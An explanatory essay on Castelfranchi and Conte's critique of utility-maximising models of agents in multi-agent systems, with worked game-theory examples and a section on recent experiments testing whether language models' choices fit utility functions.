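# Castelfranchi and Conte on the limits of economic and strategic rationality for agents

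## The economic model of agents and why AI researchers adopted it

"Limits of economic and strategic rationality for agents and MA systems" is a 1998 article by Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rosaria Conte, researchers at Italy's National Research Council. Castelfranchi works on cognitive psychology and AI, and Conte (1954–2016) was a social scientist who studied norms and reputation. The article is about multi-agent systems, in which several programs or robots each make their own decisions and affect one another. Many builders of such systems had borrowed their model of a good decision-maker from economics and from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Castelfranchi and Conte thought this model was useful but insufficient.

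The article fills pages 127 to 139 of volume 24 of *Robotics and Autonomous Systems*. A forerunner with almost the same title appeared at a workshop in Ronneby, Sweden, in May 1997. In the workshop's proceedings, *Multi-Agent Rationality*, Boman and Van de Velde (1997) described the field as moving from studying individual rationality to studying group rationality. According to researchr, the article comes directly after one in the same journal issue by Michael Wellman and Peter Wurman, who held the opposing view and wanted agents to deal with one another through markets.

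Early research on distributed AI mostly assumed that all the agents in a system had the same goals, or at least goals that did not conflict. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) named this the "benevolent agent assumption" and dropped it. They pointed out that an automated secretary has to agree on a meeting time with somebody else's secretary while still representing its owner's wishes. Similarly, vehicles from two allied armies may meet while on different missions. In such cases the agents' goals partly conflict, but there is usually some bargain that would help both sides. A designer therefore needs an account of how self-interested agents will act when they meet, and Rosenschein and Genesereth took theirs from game theory.

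### Utility, games and equilibrium

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. If an action has uncertain results, the agent multiplies the utility of each result by its probability and adds up the products to get the action's expected utility. Economists call an agent rational if it takes the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose a delivery robot assigns a utility of 10 to a punctual parcel and 2 to a late one. If a road is clear four times in five, and the parcel is late only when the road is blocked, taking that road has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. The robot should therefore prefer it to an option certain to yield 8. The numbers don't have to represent money. Srinivasa and Deshmukh (2021), in *Paradigms of Computational Agency*, trace the method to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern,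 who derived the numbers from an agent's preferences between pairs of options.

In a game, each player's utility depends on the other players' choices as well as its own. Suppose two programs, A and B, belong to different firms, and each has a file the other could use. A program loses 2 units of utility if it sends its file and gains 5 if it receives the other's. Each must decide whether to send before it learns what the other has done. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

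| | B sends | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends** | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| **A withholds** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B will send. A's expected utility from sending is 3*q* − 2(1 − *q*), or 5*q* − 2. Its expected utility from withholding is 5*q*. Withholding is better by 2, the cost of sending, whatever A believes about B. The same holds for B, so both withhold and get 0.

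That pair of choices is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. A program that switched to sending while the other still withheld would lower its payoff from 0 to −2. Both programs would get 3 instead of 0 if both sent, but that is not an equilibrium, because either could then raise its payoff to 5 by withholding. Game theorists call any game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the standard example of individually rational choices that leave everyone worse off.

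An engineer, unlike the prisoners, may be able to change the game. In Rosenschein and Genesereth's model, each agent lists the joint moves it would accept, and any move on both lists can become a binding deal. If A offers "I withhold, you send" and "we both send", and B offers the same two with the roles reversed, the lists overlap only at mutual sending. Rosenschein and Genesereth also proved that each agent can safely omit from its offers an outcome like mutual withholding, which is worse for both players than another outcome, if it assumes that the other's offers are rational and fixed in advance. The model assumes that something compels the agents to keep their promises, which may be easy to arrange on a network with an operator.

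### The case for economic agents

Jeffrey Rosenschein developed this approach with Gilad Zlotkin, and their book *Rules of Encounter* came out in 1994. According to Rosenschein's own history of the research on Hebrew University's website, the 1985 paper was the first to apply game theory to multi-agent problems in AI, and his work with Zlotkin from 1989 onwards introduced mechanism design. Mechanism design is the part of economics that studies how to set rules so that self-interested players produce the result the designer wants.

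One of Rosenschein and Zlotkin's examples is a telephone that collects bids from rival carriers each time its owner makes a long-distance call. Suppose the cheapest carrier could profitably take the call for 18 cents a minute and the next cheapest for 20. If the lowest bidder wins and is paid its own bid, the cheapest carrier has a reason to guess at its rivals' costs and ask for more. It may bid 21 cents and lose a call that it could have carried at the lowest cost. If the lowest bidder is instead paid the second-lowest bid, its own bid no longer affects its price, so it does best to bid its true minimum. The customer pays 20 cents instead of 18, but the carriers have no reason to spend money on outguessing each other.

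Their postmen example shows how much such results depend on details. Two postmen have letters for addresses on a circular route. Each would walk 8 units to deliver his own letters, and one of them could deliver everything in the same 8. If both are honest, they toss a coin for the whole job, and each expects to walk 4. But suppose one postman hides a letter for a nearby address and claims to have only 6 units of work. If the rules allow only fixed divisions of the letters, the honest postman has to deliver all the declared ones, since nobody who claims 6 units of work would agree to walk 8. The liar then secretly delivers the hidden letter and walks 2.

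Rosenschein and Zlotkin's remedy was to make the postmen bargain over the probability that each will deliver all the declared letters. The liar's probability, *p*, is set to maximise the product of the two apparent gains. The liar's apparent gain is 6 − 8*p* and the honest postman's is 8*p*, so the product is greatest at *p* = 3/8. The liar therefore walks the full 8 units with probability 3/8, and otherwise walks 2 to deliver the hidden letter. The average is 4.25 units, compared with 4 if the liar had been honest. Rosenschein and Zlotkin proved that, under these rules, an agent never gains by hiding a task in any domain where doing two sets of tasks together takes no more work than doing them separately. In some of those domains, an agent can still gain by inventing a task if it can produce a fake letter on demand.

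Michael Wellman worked with whole markets instead of bargains between two parties. His 1993 paper *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* describes WALRAS, a system in which a programmer solves a planning problem by setting up an artificial economy. Some agents are producers, which maximise profit, and the others are consumers, each with a utility function *u* and an initial stock of goods *e*. At prices *p*, a consumer picks the bundle *x* that maximises *u*(*x*) without costing more than its stock is worth (*p·x* ≤ *p·e*). Each good has its own auction. Agents report how much they would buy or sell at each price, the auction finds the price at which supply meets demand, and agents whose plans change as a result send new bids to the other auctions. When no agent needs to revise a bid, the economy is in competitive equilibrium.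 This is close to the game theorist's "equilibrium", except that agents here take prices as given and ignore their own influence on them. Economists can prove that, under standard assumptions, no agent in a competitive equilibrium could do better without another doing worse.

Wellman tried this on the problem of moving cargo through a congested transport network. With only shippers in the market, the system settled into a pattern that suited each shipper but was not the best for the network. When Wellman added carriers that controlled the links and charged for their use, the same self-interested bidding produced the best pattern for the network. Wellman called such design work "incentive engineering" and acknowledged its limits. Taking prices as given makes sense only for agents that are small relative to the market, and the guarantees fail when unit costs fall as operations grow. Wellman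 also expected that many issues in organising distributed planning would not fit the framework, just as economics does not suit every aspect of social life. Castelfranchi and Conte made a similar point five years later.

The general argument for the programme is about open systems, which anyone's software may join. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, argued that markets have long helped people with different knowledge and aims cooperate, and that the same principles extend to software. Wellman (1995), in *The Economic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, equated designing distributed software with the economist's problem of mechanism design. In the article printed just before Castelfranchi and Conte's, Wellman and Wurman (1998), in *Market-aware agents for a multiagent world*, added that even readers who doubted these advantages should expect agents to encounter markets,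 because real commerce already runs on them.

In *Market-Oriented Approaches to Multiagent Systems*, Radhakrishnan, Sandholm and Wellman wrote that a designer cannot generally assume that agents have common goals or are subject to control. If the rules work even for selfish agents, the system can be efficient no matter who built the agents. They also answered the common objection that people do not behave as economic theory predicts, arguing that software agents should fit the theory much better because engineers build them to follow it.

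This is a good answer for agents that engineers build that way. It is weaker for an open system, where some newcomers may not follow the theory, and it doesn't settle whether engineers should build agents that way at all. Radhakrishnan and his co-authors acknowledged that no market protocol can both make truth-telling the best policy for strategic agents and guarantee an efficient outcome, and that the theory of agents with limited computing power still needed work. The ambition has lasted nonetheless. David Parkes, a Harvard computer scientist and co-author of Wellman's, told Harvard Magazine that AI researchers are striving for a "synthetic homo economicus".

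### Castelfranchi and Conte's position

Castelfranchi and Conte accepted much of this. They credited game theory with sound notions and with formal prototypes of social situations, the best known being the prisoner's dilemma. They also credited it with viewing autonomous agents as self-interested, since an agent that acts on its own needs its own reason to help. They therefore did not want to return to the benevolent agents of early distributed AI.

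Castelfranchi and Conte objected that economic and strategic rationality, though useful, is not enough to model artificial agents that act on their own and deal with one another. They argued that an agent should decide not only by maximising utility but also by its goals, meaning the states of the world that it represents and wants, and by its dependence on other agents. Agent *x* depends on agent *y* for a goal when *x* lacks an action or resource that the goal needs and *y* has it. The two programs in the table depend on each other in this way, but the table shows only payoffs, not what each program needs from the other.

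### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Goals had already entered AI through a different tradition. In 1987 the philosopher Michael Bratman explained human action through the interaction of beliefs, desires and intentions, and in 1990 Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque formalized intention in the paper "Intention is choice with commitment". Srinivasa and Deshmukh describe the computer models that followed. In these models, an agent's beliefs are its information about its surroundings, which may be wrong, its desires are the goals it would like to reach, and its intentions are the goals it has committed itself to by choosing a plan from those available.

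Rationality in this tradition depends largely on whether these states fit together. *Rationality in Multi-Agent Systems* (Binmore, Castelfranchi and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of someone who intends to bring about a result while believing it impossible. We can see that this person is irrational without assigning a utility to anything. The paper also groups Castelfranchi and Conte's 1995 book, *Cognitive and Social Action*, with Bratman's work.

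Edmonds, in a review of computer scientist Michael Wooldridge's 2000 book *Reasoning about Rational Agents*, called the belief-desire-intention approach the mainstream view of how to build reliable software out of autonomous agents. The approach is partly compatible with the economic model, because it does not settle how an agent should choose among its desires. Srinivasa and Deshmukh note that some versions leave that choice to ordinary rational decision-making. A programmer can put a utility function inside such an agent, so the dispute is over how much of the agent's behaviour that function should govern.

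Representatives of both camps met at the Second UK Workshop on Foundations of Multi-Agent Systems in 1997, and *The Knowledge Engineering Review* published a report of their panel the following year. Castelfranchi and Wooldridge sat on the panel with Ken Binmore, a game theorist at University College London, and James Doran, who used artificial societies to study long-term social change. The organisers asked them three questions. How should theories of rational action allow for agents with limited time, memory and information? Can a theory of individual choice explain the properties of a whole society? Should agents reason about the good of their society, or only pursue their own interests? In the report by Binmore and colleagues, Binmore argued from incentives and equilibria, and Castelfranchi argued from the motives an agent might have besides profit.

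## Whether maximising utility describes how an agent should choose

Before answering the panel's first question, on agents with limited resources, Castelfranchi addressed a confusion about rationality. In the report by Binmore and colleagues, he described decision theory, correctly understood, as "an empty shell", a method for choosing the best move, or a satisfactory one, once somebody has supplied the agent's motives and their order of importance. The theory doesn't specify those motives, so an agent can be perfectly rational while caring about art, affection or other people's approval.

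### Motives and the empty shell

On this instrumental reading, an agent is rational if it chooses well given its ends, whatever they are. Castelfranchi distinguished this from economic rationality, which adds selfishness and the pursuit of profit. He blamed economists and game theorists for shifting from one to the other while insisting that everyone knows the difference. A programmer who borrows their framework may then give agents a narrow set of motives without deciding to. Castelfranchi thought a designer could equally well give agents benevolence or concern for their group. Such agents might be less efficient or less competitive, but they would be no less rational given their own ends.

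Defenders of utility theory can agree with all of this. Roy (2005), in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, points out that an outcome gets a higher utility because the player prefers it, and not the other way round. The preference may come from personal taste, culture, or moral or religious conviction. Suppose each of the two programs that could send each other files now values the other's payoff as much as its own. Each program's utility is then the sum of the two numbers in a cell. Sending gives it 6 instead of 3 if the other sends, and 3 instead of 0 if the other withholds, so both send, and they are still maximising utility although their motives have changed.

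Castelfranchi's complaint is therefore about how people use the theory, and it doesn't apply to everyone who uses it. Rosenschein and Genesereth dropped the assumption that agents are benevolent because their agents had to represent different owners. Wellman's producers maximise profit because Wellman was building a market. The complaint has more force against a designer who makes agents self-interested out of habit, in a system where one owner controls them all.

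A related objection is that a utility function leaves the agent's ends implicit. The delivery robot's utility of 10 for a punctual parcel could reflect a wish to please the customer or to avoid a fine. The motive makes no difference to which road it chooses today, but if the firm abolishes fines, only a robot that wants to please the customer still has a reason to hurry. Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, treated the value of a means as inherited from the ends it serves, so a change in the ends changes the value of the means. A decision theorist can get the same result by assigning utilities only to final outcomes and calculating the value of everything else from them. But then, as Castelfranchi argues, the designer has to know what the final outcomes are.

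In *Artificial social intelligence*, Conte (1999) argued that a software assistant acting for a user needs to do more than calculate the user's utility to decide which of the user's goals should prevail. New information reorders people's preferences, and new goals appear. Someone may not care about having a good reputation until they suffer from a bad one. An assistant that has stored only the old ranking cannot work out the new one.

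### Active goals and the cost of thinking

Castelfranchi began his answer to the question about limited resources with Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer. Simon argued that real decision-makers lack the information and computing power to find the best option, so they look for one that is good enough. Castelfranchi accepted this idea, known as bounded rationality, along with later work on rules of thumb and on algorithms that improve their answer for as long as they have time to run.

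Castelfranchi added that an agent should weigh only the goals that its present situation activates, and use only the information that bears on them. A delivery robot at a blocked road would compare ways round it, but would not consider whether it could earn more that afternoon by renting out its processor. He considered this different from Simon's idea that an agent leaves options out because it cannot handle them all. Castelfranchi's agent ignores options that serve none of its active goals, and he regarded this as usually an advantage, not just a limitation.

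The distinction is less clear than it seems. Castelfranchi defended selective attention as adaptive and efficient, but efficiency matters only to an agent with limited time or computing power. If computation took no time or resources, the robot could examine every possible use of its afternoon without losing anything. The remaining claim would be that a dormant goal does not motivate the agent. Someone who has just eaten does not want lunch, however long they have to think about it. A utility function can represent that too, by making the value of a meal depend on hunger.

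Binmore's answer to the same question was that attention takes up computing capacity that an agent could profitably use elsewhere. Economists model each player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, and subtract a penalty from its payoff that grows with its complexity. Suppose the two programs play the file game repeatedly. A program that always withholds needs one internal state, while a program that copies its partner's last move needs two, so it must gain enough from cooperation to make up for the larger penalty. The same reasoning can justify ignoring a goal. If checking on a goal reduces the agent's payoff by 1 and has a one in twenty chance of revealing a gain of 10, the expected gain is 0.5 and the agent should not check.

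However, an agent that did this calculation before every choice would already be paying attention to the goal. Binmore mentioned newer work that avoids the problem by assuming that evolution determines which automata exist, so no agent has to calculate what is worth noticing. This makes Binmore's view rather close to Castelfranchi's, because evolution, or an engineer, might favour a program that earns the highest payoff, and the program might earn it by reacting to a few active goals.

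### Goals that are not interchangeable

Castelfranchi's alternative to maximising is goal-based choice. A maximiser starts from its resources and looks for the use that would bring the highest return, whatever goal that use serves. A goal-based agent starts from the results it currently wants and looks for means to achieve as many of them as possible.

In 2011 Castelfranchi added a second pass in the other direction, from means to effects. Once the agent has found a possible means to its goal, it considers the other effects, good and bad, and checks that the overall balance is satisfactory. If the balance is too poor, it can give up the goal. Drawbacks therefore matter in goal-based choice, but the agent isn't looking for whichever goal would give it the most for its effort.

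The sharpest version of the claim, in Conte's 1999 paper, is that agents sometimes refuse to drop one goal for another that offers a larger net benefit. Conte explained that "goals often are not interchangeable", so an agent often can't use a preference order over them to choose by utility.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that an agent has time to pursue only one of two goals.

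| | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal A** | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| **Goal B** | 7 | 1 | 6 |

A maximiser of net benefit takes B, while an agent committed to its most important goal takes A, as long as it finds a cost of 6 acceptable. If A is making progress on a thesis and B is answering the day's email, a student might well want a committed assistant, because a maximiser would choose the email every day and the thesis would never get written. But commitment can also mean giving up a much larger benefit. If the limit is six units of effort instead of time, and there are six separate goals like B, the agent could get a benefit of 42 from them for the effort that brings 10 from A.

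A utility theorist would reply that 4 and 6 are simply the wrong numbers for the committed agent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, restate the standard result. If an agent can rank any two items in a countable set, and its preferences are transitive, some utility function represents them. (Preferences are transitive if an agent that prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*.)

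A strict priority of goals meets both conditions. Suppose the agent starts with 10 units of effort. Let *a* be 1 if it achieves A and 0 if it doesn't, let *b* be the same for B, and let *e* be the whole units of effort left over. The function *u* = 22*a* + 11*b* + *e* ranks every outcome with A above every outcome without it, because an outcome without A can score at most 21. Pursuing A leaves 4 units of effort and scores 22 + 4 = 26, while pursuing B leaves 9 and scores 11 + 9 = 20, so an agent that maximises *u* pursues A.

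The translation is less faithful when results are uncertain. With these numbers, the agent would give up a 1% chance of achieving A, worth 0.22, to save one unit of effort. To stop the agent from ever trading away even a one-in-a-thousand chance of A, the designer would have to raise the weight on A above 21,000. No finite weight is large enough to protect every chance of A, however small, so absolute priority is incompatible with maximising expected utility.

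An agent that refused to trade any chance of achieving A for B would behave strangely. Almost anything it did for B might slightly lower its chance of achieving A, so it would hardly ever do anything for B. Castelfranchi listed non-negotiable goals as only one kind among several, and people would probably trade most of the goals they call non-interchangeable if they were offered enough in return.

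### Plans and the search for options

Since a utility function can describe so many patterns of choice, much of the dispute is about how an agent arrives at its choices. Roy makes this argument about Bratman's plans. In game theory, a strategy includes an instruction for every point at which the player might have to move. But people's plans are incomplete, because nobody can settle every detail in advance. Someone may intend to get a doctorate and leave the choice of supervisor until later.

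Game theorists often study ideal agents, which can calculate anything without time or effort. Such an agent has no reason to leave a plan incomplete, because it can work out its whole strategy before the game starts. Its utilities already reflect which aims matter most to it. It never needs to reconsider, because it has allowed for every piece of information that could arrive. Roy concludes that for ideal agents, plans are just strategies, and game theorists would gain little by adding intentions to their models.

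Roy reaches a different conclusion for agents with limited minds. A couple choosing between a concert and a football match could also stay at home, visit a parent or go to the shops. They could go to the concert by tram or by bicycle, in a red shirt or a blue one. Because they already intend to go to one of the two events, they can rule out most of these options and ignore the differences among the rest before they compare utilities.

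Roy keeps maximisation as the last step and suggests judging a filter by how good the best remaining option is. He admits that the filter seems to need the full list of options, which the agent could not handle. He suggests that the filtering may be unconscious, or that the agent may start from a very small set of options and add to it. Castelfranchi's procedure resembles the second suggestion, since an agent that searches from an active goal towards the means never draws up the full list.

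This part of the critique best survives the replies. A utility function ranks options the agent already has, but the agent still needs some way of generating them. *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents* goes further than Roy by dropping maximisation from the last step too. Its thesis is that a realistic agent should choose among plans instead of single actions, and that it cannot even aim to find the optimal plan. In *The Cost of Rational Agency*, Moss adds the engineering objection that software systems made of utility maximisers are virtually impossible to scale up. His main example is an artificial economy for filtering information, designed at IBM, so the objection also applies to the market-based systems that Wellman favoured.

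Castelfranchi returned to the subject with Francesca Giardini and Francesca Marzo in the 2006 paper "Relationships between rational decisions, human motives, and emotions". In the abstract, they praise the mathematics of rational decision theory but find a big gap between its predictions and what people do. They propose a new foundation for the theory, based on a cognitive architecture (a model of the mental processes that lead to a decision). Lisetti and Gmytrasiewicz had also wanted to amend the theory, and in "Can a Rational Agent Afford to Be Affectless?" (2002) they offered a formal design for rational agents that includes some of the functions of human emotions.

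Utility theory's poor predictions about people don't show that software agents should do something other than maximise utility. Radhakrishnan, Sandholm and Wellman had already argued in reply that engineers can build software agents to fit the theory.

### Preferences in language models

That answer assumes that engineers specify what the agent wants. A large language model acquires its dispositions from training on text and feedback, and nobody writes a utility function into it. Whether its choices fit such a function therefore has to be tested by experiment.

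Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. They then gave each outcome *x* a bell curve of utilities with mean *μ*(*x*) and variance *σ*²(*x*), and fitted these numbers so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* came out as

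Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The fit was better for larger models. So was transitivity. A model that answered at random would prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, or the reverse, in a quarter of all triples. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed such a cycle.

The evidence that models act on these rankings was weaker. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. That is far above chance when there are many paintings to choose from, but a consistent maximiser would nearly always name that option.

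These were answers to hypothetical questions, but in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on whatever they chose. When models chose between questions to answer, the more capable ones again had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67). The pattern was less robust for professional tasks, where the correlation was only −0.25 after Wang and colleagues excluded models with a strong bias towards one position. A correlation that small could easily be chance. They prefer the figures for all models because they consider position bias itself a form of incoherence.

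They also found that models avoided the longer version of a tedious task, such as alphabetical sorting, more than they avoided the longer version of a creative one. Wang and colleagues note that this conflicts with the commercial interests of the companies that train the models. If this avoidance is a preference, a utility function can represent it as easily as any other, even though it is not a profit motive and no designer chose it.

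In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubt that a good fit proves much, since it is easy to find a utility function for a fixed set of choices. To test whether the preferences extend to new cases, they took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models compare every version with the same 30 other statements. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same statement. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences met this condition. Yet when the models compared two versions of an outcome directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time.

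Most sequences rose overall, but the test is strict and counts one small dip anywhere in a sequence as a failure. Still, Ajayi and colleagues didn't find that larger models were more coherent. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 58.6% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini passed 74.3%. Reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 but lowered the score of GLM-4.5.

Ford and colleagues studied a case closer to Conte's software assistants, which have to judge what their users want. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. They asked for the most the person would pay for an item, and how far the price of one offer would have to change before the person was indifferent between it and another. If a model answers that a traveller would pay at most $300 for one flight and $400 for another, it should also answer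 that, starting from equal prices, the better flight's price would have to rise by $100 before the traveller was indifferent. The models' answers often disagreed by large amounts, even when averaged over repeated questions. Ford and colleagues concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise such judgments. A model could still rank items consistently, because their test also requires the dollar amounts to agree.

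In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models using Mazeika and colleagues' method, and the utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. The researchers then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was judged best. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Judges who didn't know which outcome each piece was written for preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, where chance is 50%.

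The models could do better, since the judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to make an effort. They also took into account what the sponsor would fund, and wrote worse when it was something harmful. An agent that maximised the fitted utilities and believed the offer should have worked harder for the outcomes it ranked high.

Castelfranchi's account suggests one explanation, which is that an outcome a model prefers when asked is not an active goal while the model is writing an essay. A simpler explanation is that the rankings only describe how models answer questions about outcomes. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to find conditions in which a preferred outcome does become a goal the model works for.

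## Whether incentives are enough for cooperation

Two agents can each have a precise utility function and know the other's, yet still not know what to do when they meet. Many games, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, have several equilibria, and the players can't work out which one to aim for from the definition of an equilibrium alone.

### Games with several equilibria

Suppose the two programs have agreed to exchange files, and each must choose a format without consulting the other. The new format is better than the old one, but the exchange fails if they choose differently.

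| | B uses new | B uses old |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses new** | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses old** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both programs use the same format, whether new or old, neither gains by switching alone. There is also a third equilibrium, in which each program picks the new format with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of only 2.

Colman (2003), in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, argued that standard game theory cannot explain why both should use the new format, even though it seems obvious that they should. He took the argument from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. A has a reason to choose the new format only if it expects B to choose it. But A knows only that B is rational and in the same position, so B has a reason to choose the new format only if it expects A to, and the reasoning is circular.

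A might try to avoid this problem by treating B's two choices as equally likely. The new format is then worth 3 to A and the old one 1.5, so A chooses the new one. But B can follow this reasoning and will be certain to choose the new format too, which contradicts A's assumption that the chances were equal. Colman considered this contradiction fatal, but it arises only for ideal players, who can reproduce each other's reasoning completely, so the game is more a problem for the theory than for engineers. A program with an imperfect estimate *q* of the chance that B will use the new format should use it too whenever 6*q* > 3(1 − *q*), that is, whenever *q* is above 1/3.

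Games in which the equilibria are equally good are harder. Suppose two people each win 5 if they make the same choice between heads and tails, and nothing otherwise. Ideal players can only choose at random, for an average of 2.5. When the economist Thomas Schelling tried such a game informally, 86% of people chose heads. Two players from that group would match 76% of the time, so they would average 3.8. Heads is what Schelling called a focal point, a choice that stands out to both players. Similarly, most people choose noon when they have to meet a stranger on a given day but no time has been set.

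Colman's review also covers games that have too few stable outcomes. If three people divide a sum of money by majority vote, some pair can always outvote any proposed division in favour of one they both prefer. In experiments, people cooperate more than strictly rational players would, and earn more as a result.

Focal points come from a shared language and culture, so they may fail when agents differ. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a game designed to remove them. Two language models try to choose the same lever from several with identical payoffs, but each model sees the levers numbered in a different random order, so choosing "lever 1" doesn't help them match. The order stays fixed from round to round, so a pair that matches by luck can keep matching by repeating its choices. According to *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), guaranteeing a unique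 focal point requires strong assumptions, including that the players agree on what stands out and break ties in the same way. Copies of one model might meet these conditions more easily than agents from rival firms.

*DICE* (2026) identifies the lack of a rule for choosing among equilibria as a core source of instability in systems of several language models. If the models learn together without such a rule, their convention can drift during training and never settle. The paper proposes adding a term for the randomness of the agents' choices to the learning problem, so that the problem has only one solution. The designer therefore chooses the equilibrium, because the agents' original incentives don't determine a single one.

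### Needing the same thing, or different things

Castelfranchi and Conte started further back, with the reasons agents need each other at all. Castelfranchi and Conte (1992), in *Emergent Functionality Among Intelligent Systems*, defined mutual dependence as a relation between two agents, *x* and *y*, that have the same goal *p* and need each other's actions to reach it. In slightly simplified notation, there must be actions *a* and *b* such that

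CanDo(*x*, *a*) ∧ CanDo(*y*, *b*) ∧ [Done(*a*) ∧ Done(*b*) → Eventually(Obtain(*x*, *p*) ∧ Obtain(*y*, *p*))].

Castelfranchi and Conte described a case in which agent *x* can do *a*, agent *y* can do *b*, and both agents eventually get *p* if both actions happen. In one of their examples, two vandals arrive separately at a gallery to destroy the same painting. A guard stops one, and while the guard is busy the other tears the canvas. Castelfranchi and Conte called this accidental cooperation. For full cooperation, the vandals would both have to know that they depended on each other, know that the other knew it, and want both actions to happen.

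Two agents are mutually dependent when they need each other for the same goal, and reciprocally dependent when they need each other for different goals. Sichman (1998), in *DEPINT*, illustrates both relations with an imaginary research laboratory. An expert on telecommunications has to review a paper on signal processing, and an expert on signal processing has to review one on telecommunications. Their dependence is reciprocal, so they can swap. Mutual dependence holds between a third researcher, who wants to write a paper on multi-agent systems but can't typeset it, and a young colleague, who wants the same paper written and can typeset but has no plan for writing it.

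Sichman's agents prefer partners who share their goal, because then "the reciprocation problem does not arise". Once the telecommunications expert has received a review, the expert gains nothing more by doing the other one in return, so the swap is a prisoner's dilemma, like the original file game. The young colleague, by contrast, gets no paper without doing the typesetting. For example, suppose two programs can each do half of a job. Each loses 2 by doing its half, and each gains 5 only if both halves are done.

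| | B works | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A works** | 3, 3 | −2, 0 |
| **A does nothing** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

Each program now does best to work if the other works. But neither gains by working alone, so it is also an equilibrium for neither to work. A should work only if it puts the chance of B working above 40%. A shared goal removes the temptation to cheat, but the agents still have to settle on the better equilibrium. The knowledge that Castelfranchi and Conte required for full cooperation would let them do so. The temptation returns if some of the work is unnecessary, for example if a hundred agents share a goal that ninety could achieve.

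Dependence theory doesn't contradict game theory, since payoff tables can represent both relations. It explains where the payoffs come from, and an agent can use it to work out whom to approach and what to offer. Sichman contrasted models in which other agents mainly limit what an agent can do with models in which their skills let it do more, but assumed that agents never deliberately mislead one another. That assumption leaves out cases like the postman who hid a letter.

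An agent that depends on another has to get it to help. Castelfranchi called it goal adoption when the helper takes on the other agent's goal as its own. *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* (Castelfranchi, 1997) treats goal adoption as a basic ingredient of contracts, exchange, cooperation and organisations, and distinguishes true collaboration by the level of adoption. In the laboratory, an expert who reviews a paper only to get a review in return has no reason to do more than the colleague will accept. Co-authors who both want the paper have a reason to correct each other's mistakes and to warn each other if the plan is failing. A contract could pay for corrections and warnings too, but somebody would have to foresee the need for them.

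Castelfranchi and Conte thought that agents can sometimes cooperate without having shared goals in their minds. Their 1992 paper describes a case that is also a standard argument for markets. Buyers avoid bad products and producers want to sell, so together they raise the quality of goods, possibly without any of them intending to.

### Rivals who need the same market

Conte used markets to argue that even competitors have collective goals. Each trader wants to find partners and keep rivals from taking them. But each also needs the others to treat it as a possible partner, and a good reputation, which exists only if others preserve it and pass it on. So they all need the market to continue. Conte called this goal intrinsically collective because each trader depends on all the others to achieve it.

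She also mentioned BargainFinder, an early software agent that several CD stores banned because its aims might not benefit any particular store. An agent that represents only its user's interests can therefore lose access to the market where it was supposed to serve that user.

Needing the market does not give a trader enough reason to protect it, though. Suppose there are 1,000 traders, and one of them can gain 5 by a fraud that costs every trader 0.01 in lost business. The total loss is 10, but the cheat bears only 0.01 of it. Conte's claim that the result depends on every trader is more plausible in a small market than in this one. Reputation helps if other traders find out and refuse to deal with the cheat, but then the cheat has a selfish reason to be honest. A trader who protects the market even when nobody would find out about a fraud has to care about it for some other reason.

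### Rewards and built-in motives

The organisers of the 1997 panel contrasted Margaret Thatcher's remark that there is no such thing as society with a speech from J. B. Priestley's play *An Inspector Calls* saying that people are responsible for each other. Castelfranchi had some sympathy for Priestley's view but dismissed both statements as ideological. In the report by Binmore and colleagues, he described two ways to make agents with their own goals heed the collective interest. A designer can offer external incentives, as a government does when it taxes pollution, or give the agents pro-social motives such as sympathy, altruism or identification with a group.

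Either method works in the original file game, where a program always does better by 2 if it withholds its file. A fine of 3 deters withholding if the authorities catch more than two-thirds of offenders. Alternatively, a program that valued the other's payoff at more than 0.4 times its own would send its file whether or not anyone was watching. But it would also keep sending to a partner that never sent anything back, losing 2 each time while the partner gained 5.

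Castelfranchi observed that human societies use both methods, and he wanted researchers to test where each works better and why. He was not rejecting incentives, and designers can also accept the 1998 article's claim that economic and strategic rationality is insufficient and still use incentives, as long as they don't rely on them alone.

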